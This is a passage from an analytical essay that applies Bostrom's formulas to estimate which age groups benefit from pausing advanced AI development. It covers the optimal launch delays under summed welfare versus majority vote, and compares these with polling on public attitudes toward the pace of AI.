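A launch benefits a person only if they are alive when it happens and it succeeds. With an immediate launch, the chance of both is 1 − p₀, or 80% in the base case. With a pause of T years, it is (1 − D) × (1 − pT), where D is the person's chance of dying during the pause and pT is the catastrophe probability at the end of it. The pause helps if the second chance is larger than the first, which means

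D < 1 − (1 − p₀) / (1 − pT)

Ten years of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 7.0%. The pause therefore helps anyone whose chance of dying within ten years is below 1 − 0.80/0.93, or 14.0%. On the reference mortality curve, this includes people up to about age 60. The table gives the same calculation for other pause lengths. These figures, like the others in this section, are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas.

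| Length of pause | Catastrophe probability afterwards | Highest acceptable chance of dying during the pause | Oldest age at which the pause helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.0% | 2.4% | 70 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 9.3% | 66 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 14.0% | 60 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 18.0% | 49 |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 19.3% | 39 |

The test leaves out the years a person lives during the pause. Counting them would raise the cut-off ages by 5 to 15 months.

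People can't gain from a pause if their chance of dying during it is higher than today's risk of catastrophe, because the most a pause can do is remove that risk. If the risk is 20%, nobody with less than an 80% chance of surviving the pause gains from it, however good the safety work is.

Turning the test around gives the longest pause that each person should still prefer to an immediate launch.

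| Age now | Best delay | Longest pause still better than launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 years | 48 years |
| 30 | 19 | 38 |
| 40 | 14 | 29 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 months | 17 months |

For people up to age 60, the longest acceptable pause is about twice the best delay. The gains grow until the best delay, and waiting about as long again cancels them.

A pause affects people more the further they are from a cut-off age. A ten-year pause adds about 178 years to expected life at age 30, 112 years at age 50 and nine years at age 60, but subtracts about 200 years at age 70 and 560 at age 80.

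### How many people is that?

The next table applies the cut-off ages to the 2026 projections in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which Visic breaks down by five-year age group in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. It also covers Niger, one of the youngest countries, using 2025 figures from *Niger Population Pyramid (2025)*, and Japan, using 2026 figures from Visic's *Japan Population Pyramid (2026)*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World’s* (2026) ranks Japan as the oldest country in 2025, with 29.7% of its people aged 65 or over.

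| Length of pause | Share of the world who gain | Niger | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93% | 99% | 76% |
| 5 years | 90% | 98% | 71% |
| 10 years | 85% | 96% | 63% |
| 20 years | 74% | 91% | 48% |
| 30 years | 59% | 83% | 34% |

A 20-year pause would be better than an immediate launch for about three-quarters of the world's people, but for slightly less than half of Japan's.

All three columns use the reference curve, which is close to US death rates and so fits neither Japan nor Niger well. Life expectancy at birth in Japan is 85, about six years more than on the curve. Adding six years to each cut-off age raises the share of Japanese people who gain from a 20-year pause from 48% to 56%. Life expectancy in Niger is 61. If death rates there are twice those on the curve at every age, the cut-off ages fall by eight years and the share who gain from a 20-year pause drops from 91% to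 85%, which is still well above the world figure.

The shares also count everyone below the cut-off age as healthy, so they are somewhat too high everywhere. They will shrink as populations age. The U.S. Census Bureau projects that by 2060 at least 25 countries will be older than Japan is now.

### What if the pause buys less safety?

The cut-off ages depend on how much safer launch becomes during the pause, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The next table compares the base case with one where progress is half as fast, at 5% a year, and one with the large early gains of Bostrom's four-stage version, again with 10% a year in the third stage.

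| Length of pause | Oldest age helped, base case | Progress half as fast | Large early gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70 | 63 | 87 |
| 5 years | 66 | 59 | 71 |
| 10 years | 60 | 55 | 61 |
| 20 years | 49 | 46 | 48 |
| 30 years | 39 | 37 | 37 |

Slower progress matters most to people in their sixties, who can wait only a few years. It lowers the cut-off age by about eight years for a one-year pause but by only two for a 30-year pause. Because people in their sixties are a fairly small group, the share of the world that gains from a ten-year pause falls only from 85% to 79%.

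If early gains are large, a one-year pause helps 99% of people. That length matters in practice because *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes a leading country could pause for about a year at most before a rival caught up. Bostrom thinks a single developer could pause for only a few months before losing its lead. A pause of ten years or more would need an international agreement.

If the pause doesn't reduce the risk, the right-hand side of the test is zero and nobody passes. Counting the years lived during the pause changes this slightly for the young. A 20-year-old gains about eight months of expected life from a one-year pause even if the risk stays at 20%, because they live that year before facing it. This gain disappears by age 33, or in the early twenties using official US death rates.

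Whether a pause improves safety depends partly on how computer chips are used during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes a pause in which all the chips serve customers, which adds nothing to safety knowledge, from one in which the chips used to make models more capable go to safety research instead. In its numerical scenario, putting every chip into safety research halves the danger from a given model every 2.9 months. The scenario is based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. If the risk at launch fell that fast, a one-year pause would cut it from 20% to about 1% and benefit people up to about age 95.

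A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom describes one way this could happen, where chips and algorithms keep improving while model development stops, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. If the risk rose only from 20% to 21% over ten years, even a 20-year-old would have done better with an immediate launch.

### Children

People under 18 make up about 29% of the world's population. IPS News puts their share at about 53% in Niger, Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Children could benefit from a longer pause than any other age group. In the base case, the best delay for a ten-year-old is about 30 years, and a pause of up to 58 years would be better for them than an immediate launch.

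For a child, the main risk of a pause is that it becomes a permanent ban, as Bostrom warns it could. A ten-year pause followed by a launch gives a ten-year-old about 1,310 expected years, whereas a permanent ban gives them about 69. If the chance of a permanent ban is above about 15%, the pause is worse for the child than launching at once. For a 50-year-old, the threshold is about 9%.

Newborns in poor countries are an exception, because the first year of life is far more dangerous there than the reference curve implies. Where more than 2.4% of babies die before their first birthday, a newborn would not gain from a one-year pause by this test, but may gain from a ten-year pause. This exception would matter in practice only if a launch brought those babies better care within months, which seems unlikely.

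### Working-age adults

Most people are of working age, and the best delay varies more within this group than within any other. In the base case, it falls from about 25 years at age 18 to about three at 64. Nearly all of them would gain from a ten-year pause, although those around 60 would gain little.

For this group, the result depends mainly on how much the pause reduces the risk. For a ten-year pause to be worthwhile for a 40-year-old, the risk must fall from 20% to just under 17.8%. It must fall below 14.7% for a 50-year-old and to 7.0% for a 60-year-old, which is almost exactly the risk that remains in the base case. People around 40 would therefore gain from a pause even if safety research fell well short of the base case, while people around 60 would gain only if it made at least as much progress as the base case assumes.

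### Healthy retired people

About 10.6% of the world's people are 65 or over. A healthy 65-year-old does best with a delay of about three years and gains from any pause shorter than about five and a half years. At 70, only pauses shorter than 17 months help, and after about age 72 no pause helps in the base case.

Good health and the large early safety gains could each change this. A 75-year-old whose death rate is half the average for their age is at the same point on the curve as a 67-year-old, and should accept a pause of nearly four years. The early safety gains would make a pause of a few months worthwhile for almost every retired person.

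### People with a fatal diagnosis

Someone with a life expectancy of five years has an 18% chance of dying within a year. A one-year pause would help them only if it cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to about 2%. People with a life expectancy below about four and a half years have a more than 20% chance of dying within the year, so a one-year pause could not help them even if it eliminated the risk of catastrophe.

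Which groups gain from a pause depends on the assumption that cures arrive soon after launch. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026), a paper on which age groups to vaccinate first, describes how cancer screening and preventive drugs help only after a lag, which older people are less likely to survive. Dying patients waiting for a cure after launch face the same problem. If cures took ten years to follow, an immediate launch would not help someone with one year left, and any pause long enough to outlast them would be better for them.

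### People in countries with high mortality

Here too, the youth of poor countries outweighs their higher death rates. If death rates in Niger are twice those on the reference curve, the cut-off age for gaining from a ten-year pause falls from 60 to 52, but about 92% of people there would still gain. In Japan, with death rates on the curve, 63% would gain.

Poverty could reverse this result for young people who are also impatient. With future years discounted at 3%, a ten-year pause stops helping a 20-year-old once life after a successful launch is more than about 2.3 times as good as life now. That would be a very large improvement for a comfortable person, but someone who is often hungry or in untreated pain might gain that much if the benefits of a launch reach them promptly. The case for hurrying weakens if those benefits arrive decades late.

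### The people any date leaves behind

The anonymous 2023 forum post that predicted a conflict between age groups over the cut-off date also suggested that there was little room for compromise, because nobody could fairly compensate those left on the wrong side of the date. The author wondered whether those people might act alone to speed up AI, but doubted they would have the resources. The author also expected little public outrage, because the decision works through probabilities and doesn't single anyone out by name.

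If the whole world had the death rates of the reference curve, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year pause. About 160 million of them would be under 60 when it began. The pause would have improved their prospects at the outset, even though they died before it ended. The other 440 million or so would be over 60, and the pause would have worsened their prospects from the start. This older group would have reason to object to the decision itself, and its members could be identified by age in advance.

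Money can't make up for their loss, since a person who dies in the third year of a pause has at most three years in which to spend it. Better medicine during the pause would make up for more of the loss, but not all of it. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* explains that a treatment which immediately removes a fixed share of everyone's risk of death saves the most years of life per dose among the oldest, as long as death rates rise with age in the usual way. Yet even if treatments halved their death rate from the first day of a ten-year pause, an 80-year-old would still lose about 260 expected years, compared with 560 without the treatments. Free cryonics with a 50% chance of revival would still leave them about 185 years worse off than an immediate launch.

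Compensating the young for an early launch is no easier. If the launch fails, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, and if it succeeds, the young have no loss to be compensated for. They can still object that they were exposed to a 20% risk of death when waiting could have reduced it to 2% or 3%.

The majority agreement that Häggström asks for in *Full speed ahead!* would protect the young from AI that arrives too soon, but it would not protect people too old to wait, who would be a minority in almost any such vote.

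The conflict is smallest for a short pause after the capability exists. With the large early gains, a pause of 3.6 months helps healthy people up to about age 97 and patients who can expect to live at least about four more years. But at 170,000 deaths a day, nearly 19 million people would die before the pause ended.

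## Do people's wishes about the pace of AI follow their age and health?

American polls from 2025 and 2026 show some tendency for younger people to say AI is moving too fast, but almost none for older people to say it is moving too slowly. If people judged the pace only by their own chances of a long life, most younger people would say it was too fast and many older people would say it was too slow.

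### What the polls asked

The most direct question comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). It found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. People under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

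The direction of that age gap fits self-interest, but the low share of "too slow" answers does not. Suppose people expect a launch in 2034, the median forecast for human-level AI in the forum simulation of one young American's future. In the base case, the best delay for someone aged about 53 is eight years, so anyone older should find 2034 too late. More than a third of American adults are over 53. Even if everyone who answered "too slow" were over 53, most people over 53 would still have answered differently.

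Quinnipiac University asked a similar question with four possible answers in September 2026. Its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 30% of respondents thought American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

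Support for a full stop seems to depend on what other answers a poll offers. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk. About half that share chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered slowing down. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that wording matters, but that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

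Quinnipiac also polled 1,397 adults in March 2026 and found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) describes that concern as consistent across all age groups, from people born in 1928 to those born in 2008. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*, which reports polls for the health research advocacy group Research!America, found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to call AI a risk and much less likely to call it a benefit.

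Young people may want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to surviving a launch. Research!America's poll also found that 18-to-24-year-olds were more likely to name a shortage of jobs as the reason today's children will grow up worse off. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's release on its March survey, found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Retired people have no jobs to lose, so fear of unemployment would produce the same age gap as fear of extinction, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to people's sense of how long they have to live.

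Political party seems to matter more than age. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Small differences between age groups are also hard to detect. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a policy group that polls on AI, covers 1,007 likely voters, only 215 of them aged 18 to 34. A nine-point gap between two age groups of that size could be due to chance.

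### No figures for the sick

None of these polls seems to report its answers by health. AIPI reports results by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, reports them by party, age and how much people use AI.

That leaves the stronger half of the prediction, about health, untested. A fatal illness can change a young adult's best delay as much as decades of ageing. A pollster could test this by adding one question about serious illness, but an ordinary sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people would include few with only a few years to live, and the sickest would be the least likely to answer.

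### Why stated wishes may differ from interests

Bostrom expected such mismatches. Besides disagreeing about AI's danger and caring about one another, people may disagree about how good life would be after a successful launch, or care about generations not yet born. Some want glory, profit or influence from building AI. People can also misjudge their own interests, or adjust their answers to sound respectable. An 80-year-old who wants a chance of living longer might hesitate to tell an interviewer that everyone should run a 20% risk of death for it.

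Beliefs about the risk can easily hide the effect of age. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The next table, another new calculation, shows how the age at which waiting stops helping depends on the catastrophe probability a person believes in, with the rest of the base case unchanged.

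| Catastrophe probability the person believes in | Age after which an immediate launch is best |
|---|---|
| 1% | 41 |
| 5% | 55 |
| 20% (base case) | 72 |
| 50% | 88 |

A 70-year-old who thinks the risk is 50% should want to wait about six years, while a 60-year-old who thinks it is 5% should want no delay. Beliefs about the risk partly follow politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity went from 45% in 2023 to 44%, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%, which is too large an increase to be explained by changes in their life expectancy.

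People may also fear a different danger from the one in the model. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears fraud or surveillance may want a slower pace whatever their age.

It is harder to show that people misjudge their own interests, but the survey questions give them little reason to think about their lifespan. AP-NORC asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers, limit environmental harm, grow the economy, promote innovation and compete with China. A longer life was not among the reported priorities. A 75-year-old could answer all of these questions without considering that AI might cure the disease likely to kill them.

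### Do people want centuries of life?

An old person gains little from hurrying unless they want the years that a launch might bring. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter thought that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a lifespan of 200 or 1,000 years, since otherwise societies would give longer lifespans some priority. Another pointed out that many people, religious or not, find the idea of biological immortality repellent and associate it with Icarus, Frankenstein or Gilgamesh. Such people might dislike a successful launch almost as much as a failed one.

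These are impressions rather than survey findings, and the AI polls cover AI's pace and dangers, not how long people want to live. The closest evidence by age comes from Tsevat and colleagues' interviews with hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up little of the coming year for better health. That does not show that they wanted to live another thousand years.

If older people want only a modest extension of their lives, their lack of hurry makes more sense, since a gain of only 20 years lengthens a 70-year-old's best delay to about four years. Someone who wants no extra years and expects no improvement in their health has no reason to accept any risk from a launch.

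### Love for children and parents

Love for grandchildren gives old people a reason to want a later launch, but Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait long. He thinks the two concerns might roughly cancel out. He finds it unclear whether concern for friends favours either age group, because the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not yet met many of theirs.

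The effect of concern for family on the best delay can be calculated from the base case by adding up the expected remaining years of everyone the person cares about and finding the delay that makes the total largest.

For a 70-year-old who values a 10-year-old grandchild's life as much as their own, the best delay is about 4.5 years. Considering only their own lives, the grandparent would do best to wait about 0.9 years and the child about 30. At 4.5 years, each further year of delay would, at the current rate, lower the grandparent's expected remaining life by about 19 years, because of their high death rate, and raise the grandchild's by about 19, because the launch would be safer. Compared with a 0.9-year delay, a 4.5-year delay lowers the grandparent's expected remaining life from 1,122 years to 1,086 and raises the grandchild's from 1,145 to 1,229.

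A 30-year-old may value a 70-year-old parent's life as much as their own. The best delay for the 30-year-old alone is 19 years, but the parent has only a 34% chance of living that long. The best delay for the two together is about 4.3 years. Compared with the 19-year delay, the 30-year-old loses about 112 expected years, from 1,335 to 1,223, and the parent gains about 620, from 470 to 1,089.

| Whose lives the person counts equally | Best delay |
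|---|---|
| A 70-year-old alone | 0.9 years |
| A 70-year-old and a grandchild of 10 | 4.5 |
| A 70-year-old and three grandchildren of 10 | 8.8 |
| A 30-year-old alone | 19.0 |
| A 30-year-old and a parent of 70 | 4.3 |
| A family of three, aged 10, 40 and 70 | 6.4 |

Concern for a parent changes the younger person's best date by almost 15 years, while concern for a grandchild changes the older person's by less than four. The young lose fairly little by bringing their date forward, but the old lose a lot with each year of delay. Even a weak attachment has a large effect on the young. A 30-year-old does best to wait 13.5 years if they value the parent's life at a tenth of their own, and about 6.5 years if they value it at half. A 70-year-old who values the grandchild's life at half their own does best to wait 2.9 years.

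So concern for family does not cancel out for each person, and in these examples it brings the average preferred date forward. Bostrom's point still holds for the total. If the 30-year-old and the parent care equally about each other, each life counts twice, so the best date for the two of them together is the same as if neither cared about the other. But their mutual concern makes them want the same launch date, when they would otherwise want dates about 18 years apart. In the three-generation family, the 10-year-old, the 40-year-old and the 70-year-old would each choose a delay of 6.4 years, instead of about 30, 14 and one.

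This may partly explain why the polls show so little conflict between age groups, but it can't be the whole reason. In the base case, a 70-year-old with one grandchild would still want a launch before 2034 and should find the pace too slow. If the same person also thought the risk was 50%, their best delay would be about ten years, and they would have reason to answer "too fast".

Concern for family does not outweigh serious illness as easily. A healthy 35-year-old whose partner has five years left, and who values both lives equally, does best with an immediate launch instead of a 16.5-year wait. Even a patient who values the lives of a healthy 35-year-old partner and two ten-year-old children as much as their own should want an immediate launch, if a cure follows quickly. Many parents in that position would refuse, which suggests they value their children's lives well above their own or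 reject this way of adding up lives.

### Do people also care whether humanity continues?

Family members are all living people, so caring about them still fits a person-affecting view. The bigger dispute is whether most people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis concerns people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and he doesn't expect the average person to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers this a kind of paternalism and rejects it when it would mean a high chance of killing everyone. He cites no survey, but 86% of respondents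 in Quinnipiac's September poll supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI development, which suggests that most people would accept some delay for safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, made a related objection in the discussion of the paper. He said the model treats extinction as acceptable so long as everyone now alive lives out their days happily, which he thinks hardly anyone believes. He thinks most people care strongly about the future of humanity, even if not coherently, and pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect stores of nuclear waste to stay sealed for hundreds of years. He did not argue that people care as much about future generations as about themselves.

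Barnett, the researcher who had argued with a 25-year-old about a ten-year pause, asked how anyone could test the claim that people care strongly about future generations. Almost every measure he could think of counted against it. People save and spend as if the distant future mattered little, birth rates are falling across the world, and nearly all political debate is about people now alive. Climate change is an exception, but he argued that even there, the wish for cheap fossil fuels has outweighed decades of concern. He thought most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so the person-affecting view describes them fairly well. Bostrom agreed that governments spend much less on future generations than on amenities for current citizens, and added that government debt may even leave future people worse off.

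Jain's poll gives this reply some support. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely yet did not name AI. However, people may give a danger low priority because they feel powerless rather than because they don't mind it. A 58-year-old truck driver quoted by Fortune worried about AI taking his job and brought up the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

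Barnett's test also challenges the value the model places on a 1,400-year lifespan. If behaviour shows what people value, hardly anyone values living that long, since few people sign up for cryonics and governments don't treat defeating ageing as a priority. Someone who infers from spending that people don't care about future generations should also doubt that they care much about their own distant future.

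We can put numbers on Habryka's distinction between caring less and not caring at all. Suppose a person values humanity's survival for its own sake, as a fixed bonus if the launch doesn't kill everyone, whether or not they live to see it. The table, again based on new calculations in the base case, compares that bonus with the 1,400 years they would gain from a successful launch.

| Value of humanity's survival, compared with 1,400 years of one's own life | Best delay at age 30 | Best delay at age 70 |
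|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 years | 0.9 years |
| A tenth | 19.4 | 1.3 |
| Equal | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Ten times | 31.1 | 16.3 |

A weak concern for humanity's survival hardly changes either person's date, so the result would change little if Barnett were wrong about whether people have it. A strong concern has a much larger effect on the old, because it gives them a reason to wait that does not depend on their being alive at the launch. If a 70-year-old valued humanity's survival at more than about 12 times their own 1,400 years, they would do best if nobody ever launched. Polls about the pace of AI cannot show how strong most people's concern is, because pollsters don't ask them to weigh humanity's survival against their own.

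## What single pace follows from counting everyone's interests equally?

People of different ages and states of health do best with different delays, but there can be only one launch date. Two simple rules choose a date while giving every living person equal weight. One picks the date that maximizes everyone's total expected remaining years. The other is a majority vote in which people care only about their own survival. In the base case, the sum gives a delay of about 9.5 years and the vote gives about 18.5, or 13 if only adults vote. The delays in this section are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas.

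### Adding up everyone's years

Let S(T) be the share of the people now alive who will still be alive after T years. Their average expected remaining life, if launch comes then, is

average years lived before launch + S(T) × (1 − p(T)) × 1,400

where p(T) is the catastrophe probability at that time. The date that makes this average largest also makes the total largest. Finding the point where another year of waiting stops adding to it gives the same threshold as for one person, with one change:

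p* = (H − m₁) / (H + r)

H is the death rate among everyone now alive, which is the number of them who die in a year divided by the number still living.

Bostrom presents his main model as an analysis for the world's population as a whole, but its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 208 million deaths in 2026. Statistics Times (2025), a website that tabulates United Nations projections, gives 63.6 million, or 0.77% of 8.3 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% a year. His rate is more than three times too high because most people alive today, like the typical 30-year-old, are decades from death.

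With a rate of 0.75% to 0.77%, the launch-now threshold for the sum of everyone's interests falls from 18.6% to about 6%. At today's risk, waiting another year is worthwhile if it removes about 0.54 percentage points of risk, and in the base case it removes about two points. Safety progress of 2.7% a year is enough to justify some delay, whereas 9.2% is needed at Bostrom's rate.

### How fast will today's people die?

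The death rate H rises from 0.77% because the group of people now alive gets older and gains no new members. The UN's yearly death totals don't measure this rate directly, because they also include the deaths of children born from now on.

Age counts make it possible to exclude those children. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) puts the number of under-fives in 2030 at 645 million. Statistics Times' yearly figures imply about 664 million births in the five years before that, so about 19 million of the children born will have died, or nearly 4 million a year. The same method works for the period from 2025 to 2050. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) projects 9.66 billion people in 2050, and Liu's figures put 3.25 billion of them under 25. The other 6.41 billion are survivors of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025, so about 22% of the people alive in 2025 will have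 died by 2050.

After this correction, the death rate of today's population is about 0.81% after five years and 0.92% after ten. The threshold rises with the death rate and meets the falling catastrophe probability after about 9.5 years, when both are 7.3%. Applying the reference mortality curve to Visic's table of the world's population by age gives 9.7 years.

Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong administrator, once posted much higher figures in an online argument about the ethics of working for AI companies. He said that anyone who cared only about people now alive should probably see AI as their best hope of escaping death, and he shared a table from ChatGPT to show how little time they had. The next table compares his figures with the UN's projection of all deaths worldwide, including those of people not yet born.

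| Years from 2025 | People now alive who will have died, Habryka's table | All deaths worldwide, UN projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 billion (8%) | 0.68 billion |
| 20 | 2.0 billion (25%) | 1.5 billion |
| 30 | 4.0 billion (49%) | 2.4 billion |
| 40 | 6.1 billion (74%) | 3.4 billion |
| 50 | 7.1 billion (86%) | 4.5 billion |

The first row of Habryka's table is about right, but the other rows are impossible on the UN's figures, because they show more deaths among people alive today than the UN projects for everyone, including people not yet born. In the table, half of the people alive today die within about 30 years, but on the UN's projection that takes at least 46.

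Although the error is large, using Habryka's table instead of the UN's figures would bring the best date forward by only about two years, because most of the wait falls in the first decade. The error matters much more for his claim that, by this logic, a 50-year delay would leave most people dead of old age, since about half would still be alive.

### The best date for the total

| Launch after | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths at launch | Both together | Average expected remaining life |
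|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 1,120 years |
| 5 years | 0.31 billion | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1,193 |
| 9.5 years | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1,210 |
| 13 years | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 1,202 |
| 18.5 years | 1.29 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1,165 |
| 30 years | 2.30 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 1,029 |

Life after a successful launch is so long that adding up everyone's years of life is almost the same as counting the people who don't live to see one. The best launch date is therefore close to the one with the fewest deaths from illness, old age and catastrophe combined. The total years of life change slowly around their peak, so any delay from five to 15 years gives an average lifespan within about 20 years of the best. Any delay shorter than about 23 years is better than none.

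When everyone's interests count equally, the best delay is the same as for a 50-year-old, although half the world is under 32. This is because deaths are concentrated among the old. On the reference curve, people aged 65 or over make up 10.6% of the population but about 70% of deaths in the coming year. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995.

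The next table changes one part of the base case at a time.

| Assumption | Best delay for the sum |
|---|---|
| Base case | 9.5 years |
| Safety progress of 5% a year | 7.9 |
| Safety progress of 20% a year | 7.9 |
| Large early gains, with the capability already here | 5.6 |
| 3% discounting, life equally good after launch | 11.3 |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | 2.4 |

The pace of safety work has the weakest evidence behind it, but halving or doubling it shortens the best delay by less than two years. The value people place on a better life matters far more. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch, the best delay drops to about two years.

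In the same thread, Habryka discussed a rule of thumb used by supporters of faster AI, that development should slow down only if each year of delay lowers extinction risk by more than one percentage point. He objected that anyone who followed it consistently would accept a 1% chance of extinction every year, and so would more likely than not cause extinction within a century. Another participant replied that the trade-off arises only once, because few other technologies offer long life in exchange for human control. This participant thought that even on the narrow moral view, a delay of about ten years probably made sense if people used weaker, controlled AI systems in the meantime.

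The model's result supports the reply. The best plan is a single launch at a 7.3% risk, with no further gambles. The rule of thumb is a little too strict, since waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.54 percentage points today, or about 0.77 points at the best date. Someone who insisted on a full point would launch after about seven years.

### Who counts as everyone?

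About 132 million babies are born each year, which comes to more than a billion over a wait of nine and a half years. A third participant in the thread distinguished three groups people might have in mind when judging a catastrophe in 2035: those alive in both 2025 and 2035, everyone alive in 2035, and everyone alive in 2035 plus the descendants they would have had. Bostrom's model uses the first group, which the participant suspected is the rarest in ordinary moral thinking.

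Including people born later lengthens the delay only slightly. Suppose people remake the decision each year on behalf of everyone then alive, including newborns. The death rate of that population rises only from 0.77% to about 0.84% over ten years, because young people keep joining it, and launch comes after a little over ten years instead of nine and a half.

### Putting the date to a vote

Adding up everyone's gains and losses lets large losses for a few outweigh small gains for many, while a majority vote counts only which date each person prefers. When there are several options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can't happen if voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one best date and likes other dates less the further they lie from it in either direction.

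In the base case, everyone on the reference curve has them. The proof uses the rule that waiting longer helps a person as long as the catastrophe probability is above their own launch-now threshold at the time. For someone with death rate h, that threshold can be rewritten as

p* = 1 − (r + m₁) / (h + r)

A person's death rate h rises every year as they age, which shrinks the fraction and raises their threshold. Steady safety work lowers the catastrophe probability every year, so the threshold and the probability cross at most once. Waiting increases the person's expected life until they cross and reduces it afterwards. If the threshold is already above the probability today, any delay reduces expected life, so the best delay is zero. Discounting and a better life after launch change the constants in the formula but not its shape, so the proof still holds.

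If everyone is ordered by their best date, the middle person's date can't lose a majority vote to any other date. Everyone whose best date is the same or earlier prefers it to any later date, because the later date is further from their own best date, and they make up at least half the voters. The same reasoning applies to earlier dates. This is the median voter theorem.

On the reference curve, the best delay falls steadily with age, so the median best delay is that of a person of median age. Visic puts the world's median age at 31.1 in 2026. The best delay at that age is about 18.5 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 2.9%.

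The vote gives a delay almost twice as long as the sum because it ignores how much people stand to gain or lose. If the wait is 18.5 years instead of 9.5, a 31-year-old gains about 39 expected years and a 70-year-old loses about 440, but their votes cancel out. Choosing the voters' date loses people an average of about 45 expected years each.

### Votes without children, and votes by country

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. If they have no vote, the median voter is about 42, and that voter's best delay falls to 13 years, at a risk of 5.1%. This is much closer to the delay that maximizes the sum, and average expected life is only about eight years below its peak. But this vote leaves out the people with the longest to live. If parents cast a vote for each child in the child's interest, the result would go back to 18.5 years.

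The outcome also depends on which country votes. If the reference curve applied everywhere, the median ages in Visic's table would give a winning delay of about 26.5 years in Niger (median age 15.7), 19.4 in India (29.2), 14.8 in the United States (38.7) and 9.4 in Japan (50.2). Niger's higher death rates would shorten its delay somewhat. More than three-quarters of people live in Asia and Africa, so voters there would largely decide a world vote on a technology that a few companies in rich countries and China are building.

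Such a vote would also have to be final. If people could vote again each year, the median voter 18 years from now would be someone else in their thirties, with good reason to wait longer, rather than today's 31-year-old, who would be almost 50. If the median age stayed at 31, yearly votes would delay launch by about 55 years on the reference curve, or about 34 years on official US death rates, which are higher for young adults. This is a milder form of Bostrom's worry about a committee that keeps postponing launch. The sum is much less exposed to this problem, as the small shift from 9.5 to about ten years shows.

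### When preferences have more than one peak

The proof works only if the risk keeps falling and each person's threshold keeps rising. Uneven safety progress can break the second condition, because the threshold also depends on r, the speed of that progress. A slowdown raises the threshold, so the condition still holds. In Bostrom's four-stage version, once the capability exists, safety progress only slows, so everyone still has a single peak.

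If safety progress stalls and then jumps, a person's preferences over launch dates can have two peaks. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for five years, then drops to 10% overnight because researchers find a reliable way to check a system's goals. For a 65-year-old, an immediate launch gives 1,120 expected years, a launch after four years about 1,048, and a launch after five about 1,154.

If people differ only in age, the vote still has a clear winner. The later of any two launch dates may be safer, but older people are more likely to die between the two. So if a 40-year-old prefers the later date, everyone younger does too, and if a 40-year-old prefers the earlier date, so does everyone older. The person of median age is therefore always on the winning side, however unevenly safety improves.

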